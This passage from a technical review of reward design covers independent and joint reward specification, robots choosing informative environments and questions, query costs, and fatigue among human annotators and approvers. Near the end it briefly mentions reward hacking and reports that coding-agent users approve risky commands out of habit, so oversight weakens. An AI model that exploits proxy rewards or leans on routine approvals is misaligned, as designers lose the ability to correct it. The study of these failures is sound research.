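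All participants in the grid-world study used independent design first. Ratner and colleagues thought this might have put independent design at a slight disadvantage, since people get better with practice. But participants may also have been tired by the time they reached joint design. In the arm study, the order varied between participants, and independent design was still significantly better on time, regret and ease of use. The order alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

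### The augmented joint baseline

In ordinary joint design, unlike independent design, the designer has to write one reward that works in every environment, and the robot takes that reward literally instead of treating it as evidence. If independent design leads to lower regret, either difference could be the cause.

Ratner and colleagues therefore added a second baseline, augmented joint design. The designer still writes one reward $\tilde w$ for all the environments, but the robot treats it as evidence and plans with the mean of the resulting posterior:

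$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

This comparison is a fairer test of whether separate questions help, because the robot uses the answers in the same way under both methods. The ordinary baseline is still useful for estimating how much an engineer would gain by changing her current practice. Augmentation reduced the regret of joint design in the grid world, but independent design still had significantly lower regret in both studies.

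The difference in regret probably arose because participants got closer to the target paths when they worked on one environment at a time. The two formulas differ only in whether the same proxy appears in every factor, and each factor depends only on the path its proxy produces. If a participant had reproduced every target path exactly under both methods, the two posteriors would have been identical. Apart from sampling noise, the difference in regret must therefore come from differences in the paths. Independent design might still save time for a designer who never made mistakes, but her robot would learn nothing more from it.

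### Why easy environments reveal little

Ratner and colleagues measure how hard an environment is for the designer by its feasible set, which contains every reward function that makes the robot follow the desired path there, or a path close enough to it.

Suppose the only unknown is the weight on grass. Its true value is −3, dirt has a weight of −1, and Alice sets the grass weight with a slider that runs from −10 to 0. In one environment, the robot can cross five cells of dirt or two of grass. It should take the dirt, and does so if the grass weight is below −2.5, which covers three quarters of the slider. In another, it can cross five cells of dirt or one of grass. It should take the grass, and does so if the weight is above −5, which covers half of the slider. Only the weights between −5 and −2.5, a quarter of the slider, lead to the right choice in both environments.

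If Alice tried settings at random, she would need an average of 1.3 tries to find one that works in the first environment and 2 in the second. To find a single setting that works in both, she would need an average of 4 tries and would have to check both environments each time.

The same proportions determine how much the robot learns. If every setting was equally likely at the start and Alice makes no mistakes, the first answer rules out a quarter of the slider and provides 0.4 bits of information. The second answer alone rules out half and provides 1 bit. Together they rule out three quarters and provide 2 bits. A larger feasible set makes Alice's task easier, but her answer then rules out fewer rewards. In an environment where every setting worked, she would finish immediately and the robot would learn nothing.

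Ratner and colleagues tested this in the grid world with 80 more participants, divided among four sets of environments. The feasible sets were either large or small, and so was their overlap, meaning the rewards that work in all five environments. Participants using independent design spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets. Those environments also led to higher regret afterwards, as we would expect from the slider example. Regret was highest when the feasible sets and their overlap were both large, and lowest when both were small.

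Independent design took less time and produced lower regret overall. The reduction in regret was statistically significant only when the feasible sets were large. When they were small, the reduction was smaller because each environment was hard even on its own. Independent design works best when each environment is easy but a reward that works in all of them is hard to find. The robot then learns from the combination of separate rewards, as it did from the two positions on Alice's slider.

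More environments don't always provide more information. Larian and colleagues describe two small grids with the same true reward and the same two kinds of cell, but different layouts. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit the second don't fit the first. If the robot already knows the best behaviour throughout the first grid, it learns nothing more about the reward from a perfect answer about the second.

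But an environment that looks easy for the robot can still be informative. He and Dragan, who used both independent and joint design in their work on choosing environments, found useful edge cases on fairly empty roads.

### How many features and environments?

In another study with 80 new participants, Ratner and colleagues varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Independent design tended to do better than joint design when three or four were present. With all five, it did about as well as joint design, since the designer had to consider every weight in every environment anyway. The two methods also performed similarly with only two terrains, which Ratner and colleagues had expected because the trade-offs are then trivial.

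The evidence for this pattern is strongest for ease of use. The differences in time and regret at three and four terrains were too small to remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, although more targeted tests supported them.

A final study, also with 80 participants, varied the number of environments. Independent design led to lower regret and was easier to use overall. It took significantly less time with five environments, but the difference in time was not significant with three, seven or nine.

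This is surprising if one thinks of design as a random search. Suppose half of all rewards work in each environment, regardless of which work in the others. Designing for five environments would then take an average of 10 tries separately and 32 jointly, and designing for nine would take 18 and 512. Separate design should therefore save more time as environments are added. But people probably search more intelligently, and a reward that works in five varied environments may already work in the next four, while separate design still requires writing a new reward for each one.

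Across these follow-up studies, independent design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than in the two main studies. Part of the reason may be that Ratner and colleagues had chosen the original grid worlds so that no environment contained every terrain. This was reasonable, since a self-driving car never meets every kind of weather and road at once, but it is also the condition that suits their method best. The larger figures are therefore probably optimistic for designers whose environments all involve the same trade-offs. In the published abstract, Ratner and colleagues call independent design faster, easier to use and better in quality than joint design, but they describe the follow-up studies more mildly, writing that it "compares favorably".

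### A cheaper question with a better answer

The studies compare two ways of asking the designer, and neither includes hedging. Whenever the robot had a posterior, it planned with its mean. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the remaining uncertainty, and they mention risk-averse planning as an alternative. So we don't know whether a cautious robot with a single joint reward would have done as well as a robot that had five separate rewards and planned with the mean.

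The results still matter for the choice between asking and hedging, because the form of a question affects both how much reward the robot loses by asking and how reliable the answer is. Suppose the earlier robot, which can cross unfamiliar terrain or make a detour, has one crossing to make, a question lowers its reward by 3.4, and the designer answers wrongly 20% of the time. If the robot would otherwise take the detour, the answer is worth 3.8 − 5.1 × 0.2, or about 2.8. That is less than 3.4, so the robot should hedge. If an easier form of the question halves both the loss and the error rate, the robot loses only 1.7 by asking and the answer is worth about 3.3, so it should ask. These numbers are invented, but the user studies also found improvements in both respects. A designer who has tried only joint design may therefore give up on questions too early.

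It is less certain how far this applies to real designers, because the participants were copying a path. Ratner and colleagues set the task up this way to keep differences in personal taste from affecting the results, and they list it as a limitation. The studies measure how well people can find weights for behaviour they have already seen, but Alice would also have to decide how the robot should behave in each environment. If she judged one environment mainly by speed and the next mainly by safety, her separate rewards could conflict in ways she would have had to notice in a joint design.

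The participants also had a slider for every relevant feature, so they couldn't forget one as Alice forgot lava. Independent design can reveal the weight on lava only if one of the environments contains lava and Alice's reward affects whether the robot enters it. The experimenters chose the environments in these studies. Real robots may have a very large number of possible training environments, and Ratner and colleagues left open how to select a useful subset.

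## Letting the robot choose the environment to ask about

In He and Dragan's assisted robust reward design, the robot chooses the environments to ask about. Usually, a designer picks some driving scenes, writes a reward that works in them, and tests the car until it does something wrong. She then adds that scene to her collection, revises the reward and continues testing, sometimes after the car is already on the road. She can only make each revision after she happens to find a failure. With assisted robust reward design, the robot looks for revealing scenes during development and asks her to revise the reward for them.

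### A decision problem with a hidden state

He and Dragan treat reward design as a higher-level Markov decision process, separate from the driving task. Its state consists of the environments the designer has worked on so far, which the robot can observe, and the true reward $w^*$, which it can't. Each action adds one environment to the set. The designer responds with a new proxy, which the robot uses as evidence about $w^*$. The proxy can cover all the environments so far, as in joint design, or only the new one, as in independent design.

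The aim is to choose a set of environments $S$ that leads to good behaviour in deployment:

$$\max_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \mid S}\big[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi_{w,M}) \,\big]$$

Here $M$ is a deployment environment, $w$ is a reward drawn from the posterior after the designer has answered for every environment in $S$, and $\xi_{w,M}$ is the best trajectory for $w$ in $M$. The formula averages the true reward of that trajectory over the posterior and the deployment environments.

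The robot can't maximise this directly, because it has no access to the deployment environments during development. It also doesn't know the true reward, although it could average over its posterior instead. He and Dragan therefore substitute the simpler goal of identifying the true reward. A robot that knew the true reward exactly would have no regret in any environment.

The robot then proposes the environment with the largest information gain. To estimate the gain, it predicts the designer's answer by drawing a possible true reward from its posterior and assuming that she would write exactly that reward. Real designers make mistakes, so this shortcut probably overstates how much an answer will reveal, but He and Dragan report that it works well in practice. They also expect that planning over several questions could do better than the robot's current method, which looks only one question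 ahead.

The robot represents the posterior as a set of 500 candidate rewards, called particles. After each answer, it weights every particle by how likely the designer would have been to write her proxy if that particle were the true reward. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so likely rewards appear several times and unlikely ones disappear. This method, particle filtering, can lose the true reward if early answers make it look improbable. A reward with a probability of 0.1% has a 61% chance of being left out of a draw of 500, and later draws from the remaining particles can't bring it back.

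### Showing Alice a map with lava

Suppose Alice has written her proxy for grass and dirt. The robot has settled on weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +1 equally likely. Before it has to cross lava, it can propose one of three maps to her. With $\beta = 1$, the gains are as follows.

| Choice of routes on the map | Best route if lava is −10 | Best route if lava is 0 or +1 | Information gain | Chance that the mean planner's route is wrong |
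|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cells of dirt or 3 of grass | Dirt | Dirt | 0 | 0 |
| 8 cells of dirt or 2 of lava | Dirt | Lava | 0.92 bits | 1 in 3 |
| 30 cells of dirt or 2 of lava | Lava | Lava | Almost 0 | 0 |

The robot proposes the second map. The third also contains lava, but the detour around it is so long that Alice would cross the lava under every candidate reward, so the robot would learn almost nothing from her answer.

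On the second map, a robot that plans with the mean lava weight of −3 drives into the lava, and Alice can watch this on a screen. If she revises her reward so that the robot takes the dirt, the probability that lava is harmful rises from a third to over 99.9%. If she is happy with the shortcut, the robot can use similar shortcuts from then on.

A robot that hedged would face this choice only after deployment. It would then take the detour every time, even if lava was harmless, and if its cautious rule failed, it would enter real lava.

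### Why an informative environment is often a failure

If every plausible reward leads to the same route, Alice's answer is predictable and the robot's route is right whichever reward is true. If the plausible rewards lead to different routes, her answer helps to tell them apart, and any route the robot chooses is wrong under some of them. Searching for informative environments therefore tends to find ones where the current reward fails, even though He and Dragan don't search for failures.

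The size of the failure also matters, up to a point. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and each favors its own route by only 0.2. A designer with $\beta = 1$ then picks the better route 55% of the time, and her answer provides less than 0.01 bits of information. But once the difference is large enough for her to choose reliably, a larger one adds no information, so a mistake that loses 1,200 is no more informative than one that loses 12.

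He and Dragan acknowledge that they have no formal analysis of the link between information and failure. Later work provides part of that analysis for robots that learn from demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if a learned policy has a significant probability of choosing badly in some state, there is a state where watching an expert provides at least a certain amount of information on average. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves that, after enough initial data, the loss in an available environment is at most the information still to be gained there times a factor that depends on the accuracy of the reward estimate, so a serious failure can't persist in an environment where the robot has little left to learn.

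These results show that failures are informative, but an environment can also be informative without causing a failure. When Villin and colleagues let a learner choose among 100 random mazes, it often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. Their simulated expert moved at random in these mazes, which revealed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. A human designer would have no mistake to correct in such a maze, and might just report it as a bug.

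One could instead choose environments by regret. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the environment where even the best plan under the current posterior has the highest expected regret:

$$\max_{M}\; \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\, w^\top\phi(\xi^*_{w,M}) - w^\top\phi(\xi) \,\big]$$

where $\xi^*_{w,M}$ is the best trajectory for $w$ in $M$. On Alice's second map, the shortcut has an expected regret of 4 and the detour has 6, so the map scores 4. The other two maps score 0. Both criteria select the same map here, but regret would also give priority to the mistake that loses 1,200. And it ignores uncertainty that changes no decision, as in the example of gravel and sand.

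One test of this approach used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move the walls and then watch an expert find a way through. After three mazes, it had located every goal and all the lava strips. In a fixed maze, the expert only went to the nearest goal, and three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either.

In more complex simulations, choosing environments this way was not consistently better than choosing them at random. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, rewards learned from the chosen environments scored 71 in new continuous mazes, compared with 53 for rewards learned from randomly selected ones. The scores were 69 and 53 for a swimming robot, 52 and 56 for a hopping robot, and 35 and 40 for a running robot.

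### The driving experiments

He and Dragan's test task was a simulated merge on a three-lane highway. The robot's car had to get past two traffic cones and two other cars driving at constant speed to reach the leftmost lane. The reward combined six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to the other cars. There were about 274,000 possible environments for development and 91,000 for deployment, each with a different arrangement of cars and cones. In the deployment environments, the other cars started within a narrower range around the robot's car.

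He and Dragan compared choosing environments by information gain with choosing them at random and with choosing the hardest first. They measured difficulty by summing the inverse distance to each car and cone, so crowded scenes counted as hard. A simulated designer with a known true reward answered questions over nine rounds, and they measured the regret of the posterior mean in 500 deployment environments. They report six random starting environments in the main text but five random seeds in the appendix.

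Information gain led to significantly lower regret than either alternative, whether the designer wrote a joint reward or independent ones. It also beat taking her latest proxy literally. The simulated designer was much less reliable than the robot assumed, because her $\beta$ was 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the robot's model used 1. The method therefore tolerated some error in its model of the designer. This is encouraging, since Mindermann and colleagues had given the robot the correct error rate.

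The environments chosen for information gain were also the ones where the current reward did worst relative to its average regret in deployment. Choosing the hardest environments first tended to produce crowded, repetitive scenes. The car did not fail in them, and He and Dragan's explanation is that earlier revisions had already dealt with such difficulties.

He and Dragan then ran a study over Zoom with 14 robotics experts from their institution. The experts had 10 minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards for four rounds under each selection method, in varying order. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violations in the deployment environments. These violations were driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane while merging.

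Rewards designed with information gain caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also watched the car drive under their current reward in each proposed environment, and by their ratings, information gain produced more edge cases than the hardest-first rule. In some of the scenes they rated most highly as edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules. He and Dragan argue from this that a search for rule violations would miss behaviour that a designer wants to correct.

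The study shows that people who know robotics can answer these questions, and it suggests that their answers lead to better rewards. It gives little evidence of how large the improvement would be elsewhere. The paper reports no significance test for the experts' results, and it doesn't explain how its 36 reward designs (four rounds × three methods × three random seeds) relate to the 14 participants. The violation count also gives a moment of hard braking the same weight as a moment of collision.

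The experiments lack two useful comparisons. One is with engineers who choose their own test scenes, since an experienced engineer would probably do better than random selection. The other is with a robot that hedges, which would show how many of these failures caution alone would have prevented.

### What the development environments leave out

The method works best when the development environments include everything the robot will meet in deployment, and He and Dragan warn of unanticipated failures otherwise. Their experiment seems to satisfy this condition, because the deployment scenes came from a narrower range of the same positions.

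A development set can include lava and still not give the robot enough information about it. Suppose the only lava maps offer a choice between eight cells of dirt and two of lava. If Alice chooses the dirt, the robot can infer that the weight on lava is probably below −4. On a deployment map with a detour of 20 cells, the robot needs to know whether the weight is below −10, and none of the development maps can settle that.

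Villin and colleagues separate the resulting loss into two parts for robots that learn from demonstrations. More demonstrations or a better choice of environments reduces the first part. The second remains regardless, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

In their experiments, choosing the environment made no difference when all environments revealed the same information, but it helped a lot when some were redundant and others unusual. In that case, the worst loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.126, compared with 0.196 when the learner took the environments in turn. In the mazes, a learner that chose its environments did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took them in turn did after 100.

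### Computing a proposal

To evaluate a candidate environment, He and Dragan's robot plans a trajectory for every particle. With 500 particles and 64 candidates, it must solve 32,000 planning problems for each question. Solving them took four minutes, because the simple car model allowed hundreds to be solved at once. At the speed they report for solving one problem at a time, the same work would take about three and a half hours. They note that solving problems in batches like this isn't feasible for planning problems in general, so the designer of a more realistic robot could face long waits between questions.

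Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) avoid much of this planning in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method samples the long-run values of actions and computes the rewards that would produce them, which takes far less computation than planning from each reward. They developed it for learning from demonstrations, so a robot that learns from proxies would need an adapted version.

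The 64 candidates are a random sample, so they can miss rare environments that would be useful to ask about. If one development environment in a thousand would expose a particular failure, the sample includes one only about 6% of the time. *CRED*, which asks people to compare trajectories, instead tries some environments, fits a statistical model that predicts how informative others would be, and uses the model to decide which to try next. In simulation, this usually worked better than testing the same number of random environments.

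In *CRED*'s user study, participants answered six comparisons per task with each method. For a delivery robot, the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.78 with *CRED* and 0.57 with a method that used random environments. For a robot arm, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two methods also generated their trajectories differently, so the environments account for only part of the gap. Participants found *CRED*'s questions easier to answer, which matters if a designer has to answer many of them.

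### When the designer adds a feature

A new environment may make the designer realise that her reward needs another feature. The method in He and Dragan allows this, but the robot then has to reinterpret all her earlier answers, because the missing feature may have influenced them.

Suppose Alice chose five cells of dirt over three of grass, and the robot initially considered grass weights of −3 and −1 equally likely. Her choice lowered the probability of −1 to 11%. She now adds a feature for flower beds, and the grass route turns out to have crossed one. If the robot considers flower-bed weights of 0 and −10 equally likely, the probability that grass has a weight of −1 rises to 36%, because she may have avoided the grass route because of the flowers.

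The robot can't anticipate a missing feature in the same way. If none of its candidate rewards has a weight for lava, they can't disagree about lava itself, so the calculation assigns no value to learning how Alice feels about it. The robot might still propose a map with lava for some other reason, and Alice might then notice the problem and add the feature. But choosing maps at random could be just as likely to show her that map.

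### Recent work on generated environments and questions

Once the robot has chosen an environment, it still has to decide what to ask about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker and colleagues describe a robot that works out which features earlier demonstrations left unclear, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a user study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after only watching the robot. The experts in He and Dragan's study watched the car's behaviour, so telling them which trade-off was uncertain might have improved their revisions. Merker and colleagues caution, however, that if their robot misidentifies the unclear features, the error carries over into its questions.

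The designer can also answer by stating preferences between trajectories instead of giving a new set of weights. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the proxy reward she wrote and uses these preferences to correct it, on the view that a few targeted adjustments may be enough. On benchmarks designed to expose reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone.

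Other recent systems generate difficult environments without asking a designer about them. *EnvHarness* (2026) modifies an environment to expose a particular agent's weaknesses, then trains the agent in the modified environment. This helps when the goal is clear and the agent is bad at reaching it. If the reward is wrong, more training could make the agent better at doing the wrong thing.

Language models can also write test scenes. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites many systems that use them to generate traffic scenarios, some adversarial, for automated driving. A collision is a failure under almost any driving reward, so a tester can recognise it without consulting the designer. But in scenes like He and Dragan's near misses, someone has to say whether the behaviour is acceptable.

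In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model instead uses a person's demonstrations to clarify ambiguous instructions, such as "stay away" without saying from what. This could save the person a question, but only if the demonstrations contain the answer.

A language model could also suggest hazards that are missing from the designer's maps, such as lava. He and Dragan leave open how best to pick the candidate environments, so maps with these hazards could be included. The robot would need a provisional feature for each hazard, though, or it would have no reason to pick the lava map when choosing by information gain.

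## What questions cost the designer

After the robot finds a revealing map, Alice still has to study it, decide which route she wants and revise her reward. In the detour example, a robot that would otherwise play safe should ask her when $a\,n\,(3.8 - 5.1e) > c$. The burden on Alice can change any of these four variables.

The query cost $c$ includes the time and effort the designer spends on a question. If $c$ is the same for every question, it determines when the robot should stop asking, because later answers usually add less. A difficult question raises both $c$ and the error rate $e$, so the answer takes more effort and is worth less. A delay adds to $c$ if the robot stands still until she replies. If the robot takes the detour in the meantime, the delay lowers $n$ instead, because the answer comes too late for those crossings. Fatigue makes the designer's later answers slower, less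 accurate or less likely to come at all, which raises $c$ and $e$ and lowers $a$.

### Time per answer

Time is the easiest of these burdens to measure, and separate reward design reduced it in the studies by Ratner and colleagues. But asking fewer questions doesn't always save time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed crowdworkers who judged the sentiment of words. The crowdworkers labelled one word as positive or negative, picked the most extreme of several words and labelled it, or ranked several words and marked where the positive ones ended. Simulated annotators then answered each kind of question until a classifier reached 75% accuracy. The total time for each kind is the time per answer multiplied by the number of questions.

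| Question | Time per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose questions by the information they provide per second. Active inverse reward design has not been tested this way. Longer lists of reward functions led to lower regret over 20 questions, but if Alice needs much longer to judge ten options than two, short lists could still reduce regret more per minute.

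Alice could also answer with a number. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) describes an optimiser that can ask a person which of two outcomes they prefer, or how much they would change one attribute to make the outcomes equally good. Alice might state how many cells of dirt are as bad as one cell of lava, which reveals the ratio between the weights instead of only their order. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which such adjustments took about 15% more time and effort than comparisons, so an adjustment is the better choice if it provides over 15% more information.

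### Why an easy question can reveal more

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that a robot can choose a question that seems ideal in theory but that nobody can answer. In their example, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A popular method called volume removal would have it ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the two speeds look the same to the person.

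Volume removal multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the chance that a person with that reward would give the answer, and picks the question that removes the most total probability on average. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking the person to choose between two copies of the same trajectory scores at least as well as any other question. Every candidate reward gives each copy a 50% chance of being picked, so either answer removes half of the total probability, which is the most a question with two options can remove on average. But every candidate's probability is halved, so the answer doesn't help the robot tell which reward is right.

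They choose questions by information gain instead, as in active inverse reward design. The person's uncertainty about her own answer lowers a question's score. Suppose her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from her ideal speed, and $\beta = 1$. Asked to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, she picks the better speed at most 55% of the time, and her answer provides less than 0.01 bits. Asked to choose between 2 and 8, she usually has a clear preference, and her answer provides about 0.76 bits. A correct answer to either question would rule out the same half of the range. The robot therefore prefers the easier question without a separate term for ease.

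In the user studies, each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. Participants found the questions chosen for information gain easier in all three tasks, including the one with a physical robot. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The calculation depends on a model of what people find difficult, and the 2019 paper lists this dependence as its main limitation. Later researchers have worked on that model. For example, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) changes the assumed probabilities of people's responses but does not specify which selection method to use.

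### When another question isn't worth it

*Asking Easy Questions* also gives a stopping rule. Each question $Q$ has a cost $c(Q)$, which might reflect the time it takes or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot asks the question with the largest information gain minus cost, and stops when

$$\max_Q\; \big[\, I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\big] < 0$$

where $q$ is the answer. The robot has to look only one question ahead. Answers overlap, so several of them together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If no single question is worth its price now, no series of questions is either, provided that later questions don't become cheaper.

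This works because the rule measures the benefit in bits, but that also makes it hard to compare asking with hedging. Someone has to decide how many bits a minute of Alice's time is worth. The rule may also keep the robot asking about gravel and sand. Recent systems, including the one from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, measure the benefit in reward instead. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), for example, subtracts the direct burden of a question from the value of its answer.

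If the robot values answers in units of reward, however, looking only one question ahead can make it stop asking too early. In the detour example, suppose Alice's error rate is 30%. One warning raises the probability of harm from 5% to about 11%, and the mean planner still crosses, so a single answer is worth nothing. Two warnings with independent errors raise it to 22%, and the planner takes the detour. The pair of answers is worth about 0.3, but a robot that judged the first question on its own would never ask it. If the robot measured value in bits instead, the first answer would be worth about 0.02, so the robot would continue if the penalty for asking were low enough.

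Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to set the penalty for each question, then tested their stopping rule on another 100. The robot stopped asking close to the best point. The people in their user studies answered a fixed number of questions, so those studies don't show whether the rule would stop at a point that suits a real person.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot can also reduce the burden by not asking about what it already knows. In the mug task from Merker and colleagues, the demonstrator kept the mug away from a laptop but paid no attention to its distance from someone nearby. A standard learner treats both distances as evidence of what the demonstrator wants, so it may begin with a mistaken belief about the distance from the person and use its first questions to correct it.

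The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well. It discards its beliefs about the neglected features and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when it searches for information gain as usual, it asks about them. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

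The 30.8% improvement over standard active learning was the largest in the simulations and occurred after four questions in one task, when the demonstrations had neglected two features. Across all 20 configurations, the average improvement was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. These gains came from the revised starting beliefs alone, without any explanations.

In the user study, 12 people worked with standard and revised beliefs, each with and without an explanation. Merker and colleagues told them the objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three good trajectories. Each participant then made ten comparisons for each of two neglected features in each condition, or 80 in total. Revising the beliefs and adding an explanation together produced a larger improvement than the sum of their separate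 improvements.

Revised beliefs reduced the number of questions the robot needed but had no effect on perceived workload. Explanations reduced perceived workload and made the questions easier, so they probably lower both $c$ and $e$. But some participants disliked focusing on one feature because they wanted to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward got worse again after the first few explained questions, because the answers contained no information about how to balance the features.

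These results probably show the method at its best, because the robot in the user study knew which features were neglected. A robot that had to infer them from demonstrations would sometimes be wrong.

### How many questions are enough?

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider assistive robots such as exoskeletons, where every question is slow to answer because the user has to wear the device and try a new setting to compare it with another. In simulation, they counted the questions a robot needed to predict users' preferences between two outcomes with 10% error, assuming each question took two minutes.

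| How the robot chooses questions | Questions | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Boundary lookahead simulates the possible results of each trial, then chooses the one that should most reduce uncertainty across a range of settings not yet known to be better or worse than the current one. This method also accounts for what the robot would learn about how its settings affect the user's body, which mutual information about the reward leaves out.

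Choosing questions well saved 18 hours compared with asking random ones, but almost 14 hours of comparisons is still too much for most people. The total depends heavily on how precise the robot needs to be. The test deliberately included many pairs that were almost equally good. On pairs with a larger difference in reward, boundary lookahead reached the same error after about 50 questions, or less than two hours. Most of the 413 questions therefore improved predictions where a wrong choice would lose little reward. If the goal is low regret, the robot could stop asking much earlier and accept some mistakes between nearly equal options.

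All the users were simulated, and they answered question 400 as carefully as question 1, apart from random noise. Park and Collins modeled users whose bodies gradually adapt to the device, but not users who get tired of answering.

### Interruptions and delays

Even a short question makes Alice stop what she is doing and find her place again afterwards, in addition to answering. Suppose each interruption subtracts 2 units of reward and each answer subtracts 0.5. Asking five questions separately then subtracts 12.5, while asking them together subtracts 4.5. But a robot that asks them together can't use the first answer to choose the second question. Asking them together is better if adapting the questions would have added less than 8 units of reward.

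Delay matters most when the robot has no safe way to continue. Suppose it will meet the unfamiliar terrain 20 times, and Alice's reply arrives after the first ten. If the robot takes detours while it waits, a perfect answer adds 3.8 at each of the remaining ten crossings, for a total of 38 instead of the 76 an immediate answer would have added. If it can't take a detour, it has to stand still or risk crossing the terrain, and the delay may matter more than the time Alice spends answering.

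### Do people get worse as questions accumulate?

The evidence on fatigue comes mostly from people who label data or supervise software. None of the studies below measures fatigue in reward designers.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 Setswana tweets. Their agreement, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention.

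But fatigue may not be the main reason agreement dropped. The students worked faster as they went on, though most of the speedup came before the drop. The best predictor of disagreement was how far apart in time they had labelled the same tweet, and the later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines at their university.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), by contrast, found little change in how two annotators labelled sentences from research papers. The annotators unknowingly saw 80 of the sentences twice, and one gave the same label both times to 61 of them, the other to 67. The share of sentences they found annoying also stayed mostly flat within each batch. With only two annotators, this is weak evidence against fatigue, but it shows that a decline isn't inevitable.

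Preference labelling is closer to what Alice does. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when people chose between two responses, and by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale. Each group had only five annotators, and an hourly rate doesn't show whether quality fell because of the number of questions or the length of the session.

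### Routine approval in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, often ask permission before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that users are careless.

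In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check.

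Some people stop answering questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. Experience may also change how people supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent.

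Routine approvals can mislead a system that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, rather than growing trust. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that an action is harmful and assumes that each approval has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. After five approvals, it calculates a probability above 99.99% that the action is safe, even if the person never read the questions.

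### Where a tired designer should stop

Suppose a robot will come to ten kinds of unfamiliar terrain once each, and can ask Alice one question about each of them. Crossing is worth 10 or −20 and the detour is worth 6, as before, but the probability of harm is now 20%. At that probability, the detour is the better plan without an answer, even for a robot that uses the mean, so Alice doesn't get credit for risks the robot could have taken anyway. With the earlier probability of 5%, an answer chosen by coin toss would seem to be worth 1.25 to a robot that hedges, because it would cross half the time.

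If Alice's error rate is $e$, following her answer adds $3.2 - 8.4e$ to the expected reward. Her error rate starts at 5% and rises by 5 percentage points with each question. Each question also subtracts 1 from the reward.

| Question | Error rate | Reward added by the answer | After the cost of 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.36 | 1.36 | 3.14 |
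| 3 | 15% | 1.94 | 0.94 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.52 | 0.52 | 4.60 |
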